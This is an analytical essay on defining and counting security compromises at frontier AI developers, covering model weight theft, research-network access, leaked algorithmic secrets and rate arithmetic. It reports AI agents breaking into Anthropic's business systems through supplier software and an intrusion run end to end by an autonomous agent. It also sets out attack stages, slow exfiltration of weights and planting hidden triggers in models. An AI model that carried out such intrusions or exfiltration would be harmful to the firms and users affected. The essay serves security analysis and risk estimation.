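# Defining what counts as a compromise when estimating security risk to AI developers

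## What a compromise estimate counts

A compromise estimate is a figure for how often intruders break into an organisation, or how likely they are to do so in a given period. At frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time, security specialists usually worry most about losing the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model. Two careful people with the same beliefs about attackers can still publish very different estimates because they counted different events.

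The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, states that as of December 2025 there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It also mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Both statements are true because they count different events. Someone inside a mail system has a foothold, meaning an intruder's first working access to any of a firm's systems or accounts. Weight theft is much narrower and requires that a usable copy of the weights leave the developer's control without permission. A forecaster asked about "compromise" could therefore start from a public count of at least one foothold or from a count of zero confirmed weight thefts.

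The count of zero also depends on what "theft" means. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. The two were Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, plays down the Llama case. Meta was giving the weights to almost anyone who asked and planned to release them anyway, and as Nevo understands it, one person who had them put them online. Whether this counts as weight theft depends on whether the weights must be taken from the developer, or whether it is enough that an authorised recipient shared them without permission.

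### Why thieves want the weights

Weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to run such a model for a thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A thief also avoids having to collect training data and improve the algorithms. The thief still needs some computing power and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

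A developer can monitor what customers do through its own service, but it cannot monitor a stolen copy running on someone else's machines. Further training can also remove the refusals that the developer built in. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that pushes a company to deploy its models safely.

It is less clear how long a stolen model stays valuable as newer models appear. Nevo said in 2024 that this depends on the thief's purpose. A stolen model becomes less useful over time to a state trying to catch up, though the theft might still save it years. Someone who wants to do one terrible thing with the model does not care that a better one exists. The time a state saves may be shorter than Nevo supposed, since Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best models whose weights anyone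 can download.

### The route through a developer's systems

Nevo breaks an attack on weights into parts: getting into the network, moving around inside it, overcoming whatever protects the weights, and staying undetected throughout. At a typical developer, those parts correspond to a route with four stages.

An attack usually begins with staff accounts and office systems such as email, documents and laptops. The attacker may get in through a stolen password, a software flaw, or a USB stick dropped in the car park that an employee plugs in. This access is only a foothold. The Microsoft infiltration, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, is an example of such access.

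The research network, beyond the office systems, is where staff train, test and store models. An intruder who can read or run things there has research-network access. Nevo considers machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" compared with other software because the industry is in a hurry, training tools depend on large amounts of other people's code, and some of those tools come with written warnings against using them in a secure environment.

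Access to the research network does not necessarily give an attacker access to the weights, which the developer may have encrypted or locked inside a device. According to RAND, most work with a model does not require unrestricted read access to the full weights, so a developer can put them behind an interface that lets people use the model without being able to copy it.

The thief then has to get the copy out. Frontier model weights already took up terabytes in 2024, and RAND expected them to grow. Their size makes a bulk transfer easier to notice or block. But developers have to keep their models online for customers, so they can't simply disconnect the machines that hold the weights. The architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorize.

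Some intruders can skip the early steps of an attack. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, notes that insiders already hold legitimate credentials and can avoid the elaborate intrusion that an outsider needs. Attackers can also get in through suppliers. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, suffered a breach of this kind in October 2026, and the reported attack did not involve an employee's inbox. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, criminals attacked a cloud provider on October 23 that hosted the firm's research machines. The next day they used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they ran their own program and accessed customer data.

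### Whether the zero still stands

Public reports since December 2025 describe several more break-ins at AI companies, but there appears to be no official confirmation that a frontier developer has lost its weights.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from end to end. The company, which hosts models and datasets for others to download, found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models.

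eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September the three agencies accused six China-based firms of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It can reproduce much of what makes a model valuable, but it doesn't take the original weights, so it doesn't add to a count of weight thefts. A forecaster who used RAND's scope might still count it, since that scope includes "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights.

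The incident closest to a weight theft is the other Fireworks breach, which the company discovered on October 6. Intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the firm confirmed in November that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Yang Liang (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese-language summary of the company's bulletin, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights and notes that the firm had not ruled out finding further damage. But Fireworks is a host, not a frontier developer, and a half-trained model may be of little use.

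The finding from December 2025 seems to hold a year later, but it covers only the public record. A weight theft that nobody had noticed, or that the victim had kept quiet, would not appear there. In the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, the intruders spent an estimated 14 months inside their targets before anyone caught them.

### Rate, exposure and annual probability

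Three footholds in a year at one firm indicate a much higher level of risk than three in a year across thirty firms. To compare them, a forecaster divides each count by its exposure, the amount of observation it comes from, usually measured in firm-years (one firm observed for one year). The result is a rate, the expected number of events per unit of exposure, which is 3 per firm-year in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A rate can exceed one, unlike an annual probability, which is the chance of at least one event in a year.

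To get from one to the other, cut a year into n equal slices and give each the same small chance of an event, rate/n. If what happens in one slice has no bearing on the others, the chance of getting through the whole year without an event is (1 − rate/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices shrink, that product approaches exp(−rate), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one event is whatever is left over, and for any length of time it is

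P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

At a rate of 0.2 weight thefts per firm-year, a firm has a 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%, chance of at least one theft in a year. Over five years, the chance is 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%. Multiplying 0.2 by five would wrongly give 100%. Rearranging the formula gives rate = −ln(1 − P) / time, where P is the probability of at least one theft in that time.

That derivation assumes that the rate is constant and that events are independent, and both assumptions can fail. The rate changes within a year if a developer's newest model suddenly becomes worth stealing, and a rate measured over past years may be a poor guide to the next one. Events also often happen together. Suppose the rate is still 0.2 per firm-year, but thefts always come in pairs because a thief who finds a way in uses it twice. Pairs then occur at a rate of 0.1 per firm-year, and the chance of a year with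 any theft drops from 18% to a little under 10%.

A calculation by Nevo shows how much an estimate can depend on these details. If a chief executive gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% sure of each one, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. That leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. The calculation assumes the employees act independently, although a single ideology or determined briber might sway several of them. The period is also unstated. If the 2% doubt about each person covers ten years of employment, the chance of a leak is roughly 10% a year.

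By the same arithmetic, a tally of zero is weak evidence that the rate is zero. If five developers each faced a rate of 0.05 thefts of model weights per year for four years, the expected number of thefts would be one, and the chance of seeing none would be exp(−1), or 37%.

### Four choices that make a definition

A usable estimate needs an event defined precisely enough that two people would get the same count, and a denominator to divide that count by. Defining these requires four choices: how far the intruder must get, whose systems and which intruders qualify, what evidence is enough, and what the denominator is. Fireworks' experience in October shows how much each choice can change the estimate.

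The number of compromises depends on how far an intruder must get for a breach to count. If any foothold counts, Fireworks had two that month. If the intruder must reach the systems where people build or store models, the October 24 breach counts because it ran through development machines, but the earlier one counts only if touching a customer's half-finished model is enough. If only the theft of a usable copy of frontier weights counts, there were none. SolarWinds shows the same effect on a larger scale. By Nevo's account, 18,000 organisations installed the tampered software, and the attackers then planted malware in just over 200 that they had picked out. Each stage needs a test that an outsider could apply, more specific than "got in".

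An estimate also depends on whose systems it covers. Someone estimating the risk to frontier developers would leave out Fireworks unless a frontier developer had put its own models or data there, in which case a breach at Fireworks might count toward that developer's total. Which intruders the estimate includes matters as much. The US Justice Department charged a Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China. That case would be included in a count of everything that leaves a company without permission, but not in a count of break-ins by outsiders.

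A compromise estimate also depends on what evidence the forecaster accepts, because descriptions of the same loss differ. Claims Journal reports that the early October breach affected incomplete models, which need not mean that anyone copied them. Yang lists unfinished weights among the data that intruders accessed illegally, but under a heading that describes the weights as leaked. A forecaster has to decide whether access is enough, whether a second-hand report of a leak is enough, or whether a "confirmed" compromise requires stronger evidence.

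The estimate also depends on the denominator. Over all of 2026, the two breaches count as two events in one firm-year. They might also be a single campaign, meaning a set of intrusions by one actor with a shared purpose, tools or period. Yang presents them as two phases of one operation by a profit-seeking gang, but Claims Journal reports that Fireworks linked a criminal group to the first and did not say who was behind the second. Dividing by attempts instead would require knowing how many failed, and victims seldom see all the failures. An attempt here is one operation by one attacker against one target, successful or not.

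## Choosing how far an intruder must get

Intruders get into office email far more often than they steal a frontier model, so an estimate depends heavily on how far an intruder must get before a break-in counts as a compromise. A forecaster can set the threshold at an initial foothold, access to the research network, or theft of model weights. Each threshold needs a test based on what the intruder did, because people reading the same incident report will disagree about what the intruder could have done next.

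### Foothold

An intruder has a foothold once they have logged in to one of the firm's accounts, run code of their choosing on one of its machines, or opened data there that outsiders cannot normally see, in each case without the firm's permission. Accounts the firm rents from a software supplier count too, since many companies keep their chat, payroll and sales records in them.

Good evidence would be a record of a successful login from a device the account's owner doesn't recognise, or laptop malware that has exchanged messages with an outside server. An alert that somebody tried to get in is not enough.

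A stolen password becomes a foothold once someone logs in with it, even if a thief only checks that it works before selling it and touches nothing else. An unused password doesn't count, because many of the passwords that criminals trade in bulk are out of date or useless without a second login step, such as a code on the owner's phone. A firm that finds one of its passwords for sale therefore has to check its login records to find out whether anyone has used it.

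An intruder's code running on a laptop counts as a compromise even if it has no useful permissions, because the intruder has working access, however poor. The permissions might also become useful later, for example if an administrator signs in to the same laptop.

This ruling can count many organisations that the attackers never went on to exploit, as the SolarWinds hack shows. If the intruders' code ran at all of the roughly 18,000 organisations that installed the tampered software, the intruders had a foothold in every one. The US government counted only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the attackers went on to exploit, which is about half the number that Nevo gave. A forecaster who also requires the intruder to have done something after the code ran would count about 110 on the government's figures, which is smaller by a factor of more than 160. The choice of rule depends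 on whether someone wants to know how exposed companies are, which the looser rule captures better, or how many of them an attacker exploited.

### Research-network access

An intruder has research-network access once they have opened a file or run a command on a system where staff train, test or store models. Scanning the network and seeing that such machines exist does not count. The servers that answer customers' requests are included among these systems because they also hold the weights. An ordinary customer who sends prompts to those servers does not have research-network access, since they can't open files or run commands there.

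Evidence of research-network access comes from the firm's own systems, and might be a job on the training cluster that no employee submitted, or an access key that the firm issued to one machine and somebody used from another. Outsiders mostly learn about this stage only if the firm decides to tell them. Breach disclosure laws tend to concern personal data, and a training cluster may hold little of it. This stage is therefore probably the hardest of these events to count from public sources.

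If an intruder can read the weights but hasn't copied them anywhere, the incident counts as research-network access, not weight theft. The distinction matters because a large file takes time to move, which gives the developer time to notice. At 100 megabits per second, sending out a two-terabyte model would take about 44 hours. At a tenth of that speed, which might attract less attention, it would take more than 18 days. In the meantime, the intruder may be able to run the model on the developer's own hardware, so the record of such an incident should state that the intruder could read the weights.

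It is less clear how the test applies to source code, because developers often keep their model-training code with an outside hosting company. An intruder who reads the code there learns how the developer trains its models but hasn't reached a machine that trains or holds one, so the test isn't met. It would be met if the code repository could automatically start jobs on the training cluster and the intruder used it to start one.

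### Weight theft

Weight theft has happened when someone has an unauthorized copy of the weights that is good enough to run the model, in a place the developer doesn't control. An intruder who gathers the weights in a folder of the developer's own cloud account hasn't yet stolen them. The theft is complete once the intruder moves them to their own account, even if that account is with the same cloud provider and the data never leave the building.

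The best evidence that a model's weights were stolen is a copy, found online or on a seized computer, that matches the developer's weights. A transfer of about the right size to an unknown address, soon after a suspicious session opened the weight files, is also good evidence. A rival's model that answers much like the original is weak evidence, because distillation can produce the same resemblance without anyone copying the weights.

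A partial copy usually fails the test. Models pass their input through a long series of layers, and a copy missing a third of them won't run properly. But a thief with computing power might be able to repair a copy that lacks only a little. One option is to count a copy as usable if repairing it would cost less than a tenth of the original training run. For GPT-4, using the $78 million training cost that RAND cited, the limit would be $7.8 million. The tenth is arbitrary, but people who use it would at least be estimating the same thing. A thief who compresses the model before sending it out has still stolen it, because rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size and usually leaves most of the model's ability intact.

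An encrypted copy of a model doesn't count as stolen until the thief also has the key. If the key leaks two years later, the theft dates from then, when the model may be worth much less. Forecasters who ask about a particular year need to decide in advance which date counts, because otherwise the same incident could be counted in either year.

### Matching the stages to MITRE ATT&CK

Incident reports often use terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American research non-profit MITRE. The catalogue groups behaviour into tactics, which are the aims of individual steps in an attack, and lists the known techniques for achieving each aim. Four of the tactics roughly correspond to the stages.

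| ATT&CK tactic | What the attacker is trying to do | Nearest stage | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get into the network | Foothold | The label can describe an attempt that failed |
| Lateral movement | Get from one system to another | Research-network access, if the attacker ends up there | The attacker may never leave the office systems |
| Collection | Gather the data they came for | After research-network access and before weight theft | The data may be email or chat |
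| Exfiltration | Get the data out | Weight theft, if the data are a usable copy of the weights | Any stolen file qualifies |

The match is loose because a tactic describes what an intruder is trying to do on any system, whereas a stage describes what the intruder achieved on particular systems. The theft of a payroll file, for example, could receive all four labels. Anyone who uses counts from data labelled this way has to check, for every incident, which machines the intruder was on and what they took from the firm.

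RAND ran into a similar problem when it compiled its list of ways to steal weights. It drew on ATT&CK and on ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems, but didn't organize the list around either because it wanted to focus more closely on weight theft and use less jargon for readers outside the security industry.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded only months earlier, announced that its AI agents had got into the internal business systems of Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes Claude (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Cathedral ran the test under a programme in which Anthropic lets outside researchers probe its systems and report flaws. The agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration, sales, personnel and IT.

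Much of the press coverage goes back to one *Washington Post* article about a draft of Cathedral's report, so agreement between outlets adds little evidence. Anthropic has confirmed the outline of the story, which is stronger evidence.

According to the draft, the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and workplace chat messages on Slack in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says the systems also contained business contacts at some customers and partners and basic user account records, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic says that Cathedral never reached customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or the model weights.

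Cathedral presents the result as a warning to American companies that weak points in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic says this overstates what the findings mean for national security. It also accuses Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the newspaper's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

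Anthropic says that Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the suppliers' products. The 12 hours therefore cover only the search that worked, as Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out.

Almost none of this affects which stage the intrusion reached. It was a foothold, because both companies agree that Cathedral got into the sales, personnel and IT systems. (Whether to count an authorised tester at all is a separate choice.) It was not a weight theft, and nothing in the published accounts points to research-network access. The evidence that the intrusion went no further than a foothold comes mainly from Anthropic, and *Pesquisadores acessam sistemas da Anthropic em 12 horas* (Batista, 2026) lists the code and weights under "no access demonstrated", which is weaker than "no access". But Cathedral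 sells security tools, so it would have had a strong commercial reason to mention it if its agents had reached the training systems or the weights.

Anthropic also appears to have detected part of the intrusion itself. A spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) says that the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. A foothold still counts as a compromise even if the intruder loses it within hours.

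The Slack messages are harder to classify. They were in an office system, so reading them didn't require access to the research network, and they contained no weights. But if they described how Anthropic builds its models, an outsider may have read something very valuable. A forecaster who records only the three stages would record the same result whether the messages contained routine office chat or the method for building the next Claude.

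### Why the stages are not a ladder

Many attacks by outsiders begin with a foothold and may then progress to weight theft. If every theft happened this way, the count would fall at each stage, and the rate of thefts could not exceed the rate of footholds.

Insiders are an exception, because an engineer who already works on the research network can steal the weights without first gaining a foothold. If a developer expects 0.01 thefts a year by outsiders who start in its office systems and 0.005 a year by its own staff, even a complete count of footholds would miss a third of the expected thefts.

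Insiders also make it hard to define a compromise as access to the research network. Engineers open model files every day for their work, so opening one can't count as a compromise. For staff, the test has to be whether they used their access for something outside their job, which is harder to see in a log than a stranger's login. A forecaster who can't get evidence of such misuse may do better to count insider compromises only when something leaves the firm.

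Outsiders can also start partway along. The criminals who broke into Fireworks AI on October 24 landed directly on its development machines, so they gained a foothold and access to the research network at the same moment. A step probability, the chance that an intrusion at one stage goes on to the next, would be meaningless between those two stages.

### Losing algorithmic secrets

The most important exception is valuable knowledge that leaks without anyone accessing the research network. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's study of model weights, defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems.

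To show the value of such insights, they cite the progress of language models between 2012 and 2023, when better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times the computing power for the same result. Stealing the missing methods could close that gap. However, the figure covers the whole field, and much of the field's progress was published, so any one developer's secrets account for only part of it.

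Weights are a single large object that a developer can keep on a few guarded servers, while insights are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal an insight. A two-terabyte model is more than 600 million times the size of a page of notes, which takes up around three kilobytes, so monitoring that might catch a thief sending out the weights would almost certainly miss the page.

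The attackers can also differ. RAND sorts attack operations into five levels of operational capacity, from amateur operations (OC1) to a leading state's top-priority operations (OC5). The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human spying, and other risks that don't involve hacking, as highly feasible at all five levels. Some losses involve no attacker in the ordinary sense, such as when an employee reveals too much in a conference talk.

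Because of these differences, they give insights their own scale of five security levels, separate from the scale for weights. A developer might protect its weights to level 4 and its insights only to level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. A single probability of "compromise" for that developer would average over two assets with very different protection. Someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them, but knowing the methods doesn't give anyone the weights.

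Loss of secrets therefore works best as a fourth event with its own test, which is whether someone outside the firm has learned, without permission, an unpublished technique in enough detail to use it. Evidence could be a record that an intruder opened a design document, or that a departing employee uploaded files. A competitor's use of the same technique is weak evidence, because researchers often develop the same idea independently.

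Under this test, a message that gives a project's code name or mentions that a new method worked doesn't count, because it doesn't pass on the technique. Researchers who change employers are harder to classify. They take what they know with them, but counting every such move would treat ordinary hiring as a compromise. It seems more workable to count only losses that somebody could document, such as copied files or a recorded disclosure, and to accept that the tally will miss most of what leaks in conversation.

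The list has four events, so each incident can have its own answer to each question. The last two rows of this table are invented examples.

| Incident | Foothold | Research-network access | Weight theft | Loss of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cathedral at Anthropic | Yes | None reported | No, according to Anthropic | Depends on what the Slack messages said |
| Fireworks AI, October 24 | Yes | Yes | None reported | Unknown |
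| An engineer takes the weights home | No | Yes, as misuse of existing access | Yes | Probably in part |
| A researcher explains a training method to a rival over dinner | No | No | No | Yes |

### The case for counting only weight theft

Weight theft is the event closest to the harm people fear, which is partly why RAND chose to concentrate on weights. A thief who has the weights needs little else to misuse the model, whereas an intruder with a foothold in a sales database is still far from being able to misuse it.

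It is also the least ambiguous event. People rarely disagree about whether an outsider has a working copy of a model, although partial and encrypted copies can be harder to classify. A flaw in a supplier's personnel software is much more ambiguous, because people can argue at length about whether it counts as a compromise of the developer.

Counting footholds can also make careful companies look worse. Anthropic has a foothold on its public record partly because it invited researchers to look for flaws. A developer with no such programme and weaker monitoring might have had several worse intrusions and reported none. Counting only weight theft reduces this distortion, since moving terabytes is easier to notice than reading someone's email, but some thefts could still be missed because a good spy would keep a stolen model secret.

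### The case for counting earlier stages

Counting only weight thefts leaves almost no events from which to estimate a rate. Five frontier developers over four years, for example, give 20 firm-years with no confirmed thefts. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none solves exp(−20 × rate) = 0.05, which gives 0.15 per firm-year. Any rate from zero to 0.15 is therefore compatible with the record at the usual 95% confidence level, so annual probabilities of 1% and 13% per firm are both consistent with it.

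If the same five developers had disclosed ten footholds over those years, the rate would be 0.5 per firm-year, with a 95% range of roughly 0.24 to 0.92, assuming the events were independent. That range is still wide, but it excludes many possible rates, and a forecaster could begin to see whether the rate was rising. However, estimating the rate of thefts from the rate of footholds takes further assumptions about how often one leads to the other, and the foothold rate leaves out the insiders.

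Some serious harms also happen before anyone steals a model, or without a theft. An intruder who can change files on the research network could tamper with the training data or the weights, for instance by planting a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave when it receives a particular input. RAND acknowledges that protecting a model's integrity is important but leaves it out of its study. A count limited to weight theft would miss a sabotaged model, as well as the loss of a developer's best methods through office chat.

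Estimates of tampering risk should count access to the research network and record whether the intruder could change files or only read them. Such access is much closer to serious harm than a foothold is. But few outsiders can see it, so it is a better measure for a developer's own security team than for a forecaster working from news reports.

### Which decision each event suits

I would start from the decision that the estimate has to inform. A government official who wants to know whether a hostile state could be running a particular model next year needs the probability of weight theft, as does a developer deciding whether its security is good enough to train a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The rate at which intruders gain a foothold is a poor guide to that probability, so they have to accept an estimate that depends largely on judgement.

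A count of footholds suits routine yearly decisions, such as how many people to hire for the security team, which software suppliers to drop, or what to charge for insurance against breaches. The harms at issue include stolen personal data and cleanup costs. Cathedral's intrusion is directly relevant to these decisions because Anthropic disabled the suppliers' software until they confirmed it was fixed.

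Research-network access matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a model that has already been trained. If an intruder could have changed the training data, the developer may need to check the model again before releasing it, even if the intruder didn't copy the model. Estimating the risk of such access can also help a developer decide how strictly to separate its research machines from its offices.

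Anyone forecasting how long a developer or a country will keep its lead needs to know how fast secrets leak. The rate also bears on how a laboratory organises its work, because the main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Their level 3 includes formal data classification and programmes to detect insider threats. Levels 4 and 5 add isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Those measures would slow research considerably, and an estimate of weight theft can't show whether they are worth the delay.

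## Deciding whose systems and which intruders count

A stage describes how far an intruder got, but not whose systems the intruder was in, who the intruder was or what the firm lost. A forecaster needs a rule for each of these. The rules are best written before looking at any incidents, because anyone who starts from a famous break-in will be tempted to write rules that fit it.

### Which firms belong in the count

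The simplest population is a list of named frontier developers, fixed at the start of the period. Suppose a forecaster has watched five developers for four years without a weight theft, then adds a sixth because its weights were just stolen. The record changes from zero thefts in 20 firm-years to one in 24, or about 0.04 per firm-year, although nothing has happened at the original five. Firms can join the list as their models catch up with the leaders', but they shouldn't be added because of a breach.

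For a large company that does much besides AI, the estimator also has to decide which parts of the company count. Counting only Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, might leave out the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer convicted by a jury in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets, because those secrets concerned chips and data-centre software. But if the whole of Google counted, so would a break-in at an advertising office. A workable boundary includes the units that build or run the company's AI models and the infrastructure behind them, along with the office systems those units use.

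Forecasters often want to include model hosts, cloud providers and contractors, partly because these firms hold valuable things and partly because including them gives more events to count. But pooling them with developers can produce a misleading rate. If five developers had no intrusions last year and 45 suppliers had nine, the pooled rate is 9/50, or 0.18 per firm-year. That matches neither the suppliers' rate of 0.2 nor the developers' record of zero intrusions in five firm-years. Calculating a separate rate for each group avoids this and takes no more work.

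### When a supplier's breach counts against the developer

A supplier's breach should count against a developer if the intruder reached the developer's weights, unpublished methods, private data or restricted models, or a login that works on the developer's systems. Otherwise, it should count only against the supplier.

Cloud providers' systems are the clearest case of outside systems that should count. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, explains that when customers use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, their requests go to Amazon and not to Anthropic. Copying Claude's weights from the machines behind such a service would be as much a theft from Anthropic as copying them after breaking into its own offices.

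Mercor, which sells training data to several leading American AI companies, is a harder case. Hackers took four terabytes of data from it in the spring of 2026. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, lists the breach among thefts of trade secrets from top firms and says much of the data could probably help train advanced models. Under the rule above, the breach counts against a developer only if the data included something that developer owned, such as examples made to its private specification. Without a public inventory of whose data the hackers took, it is safer to record one breach at a supplier and an unknown number at developers.

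Suppliers can easily dominate an estimate. The rate for one developer is

total rate = own rate + (number of suppliers × breaches per supplier per year × share of breaches that reach the developer's property)

In an invented example, a developer suffers an average of 0.05 compromises a year through its own systems and has 20 suppliers, each breached once every ten years on average. If one in twenty supplier breaches reaches the developer's assets, the total rate is 0.05 + 20 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.15 compromises a year. Including suppliers raises the annual probability of at least one compromise from about 5% to about 14%, and two-thirds of the expected compromises come through them. A forecaster who leaves suppliers out is assuming that they add no compromises.

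Shared suppliers also complicate estimates of the risk to the whole industry. If five developers keep data with the same contractor, one breach can add five compromises to the count at once, so those compromises are not independent.

### The Mythos Preview access

Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to about 40 companies because it is good at finding security flaws. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day it was announced.

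Dozens of outlets repeated the story, but nearly all of what they printed comes from Bloomberg and Anthropic. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documents it had seen. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported that person's account. Anthropic told the news agency AFP, in a statement carried by Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, that it was investigating a claim of "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic thus confirmed the inquiry but not the access itself. It also said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It doesn't appear to have published the outcome of the inquiry.

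According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group combined the access of one member, who worked for a contractor to Anthropic, with a guess about where the model was located. The guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor. If this account is right, a breach at one supplier helped people misuse access at another, and neither the breach nor the misuse involved breaking into Anthropic.

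The group obtained use of the model. None of these accounts mentions the weights, although a reader who saw only the word "leaked" in that headline could easily record the incident as a weight theft. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum had got in, China already had too. His worry about how many people had access is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of a second intrusion. Even if he is right, using the model through somebody's account would not give China a copy of it.

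The incident is therefore a foothold at the vendor and an unauthorised use of Anthropic's model. The group reached a restricted model through the vendor, so the incident counts against Anthropic, but only in a tally that includes unauthorised use.

### States, criminals and intruders nobody has identified

An intrusion counts as a state intrusion if the state's staff carried it out, or if the state ordered or paid for it. If a criminal steals weights and later sells them to a government, the theft still counts as criminal, with a note naming the buyer. The category shows which kind of attacker got past the developer's defences, and the note helps officials identify which governments could be running the model.

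Many intruders are never identified, and how a forecaster treats them can matter more than the definition. Suppose that of ten intrusions, two are known to be by states, three are known to be by criminals, and five are unattributed. The states' share could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Dropping the five unattributed intrusions gives 40%, which looks more precise but assumes that investigators identify spies as often as they identify thieves. That assumption is doubtful because spies usually try harder to stay hidden.

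### Insiders and the Ding case

An insider counts when something leaves the firm without permission. The case of Ding, a former Google engineer, meets that test and is unusually well documented. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to a personal account on Google's cloud service between about May 2022 and April 2023. Over roughly the same months, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

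The files described Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors described seven categories of secrets, none of which was model weights. The case counts as a loss of secrets at a frontier developer whether or not the start-up ever built anything. The loss dates from Ding's uploads to his own account, even though the files were still on Google's hardware.

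Whether this was a state theft is a separate question, and the legal answer has changed. The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On August 20 a judge threw out the espionage convictions, calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and ruling that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026; Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The trade-secret convictions stand for now. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

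A forecaster who treated an espionage conviction as proof of state involvement would have counted Ding's case as a state theft in January and removed it in August. Under the rule that a state must have carried out, ordered or paid for the theft, the case would not have counted even in January. Prosecutors showed that Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and cited Chinese policy to investors. This suggests that he hoped for the state's support, but not that he acted on its orders.

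### Authorised testers

The rate should exclude break-ins by authorised testers who stay within their permission. The number of such break-ins depends mostly on how many testers a firm invites, so a firm that doubled its testing programme could double its apparent rate without becoming less secure. Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic is excluded for this reason. If a tester goes further than the firm agreed to, the part beyond the agreement counts like any other intrusion, though an outsider will seldom know exactly where the limit was.

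Their results still belong in a forecaster's notes, because they are some of the best evidence of how hard it is for a competent intruder to get into a firm.

### AI agents without a human attacker

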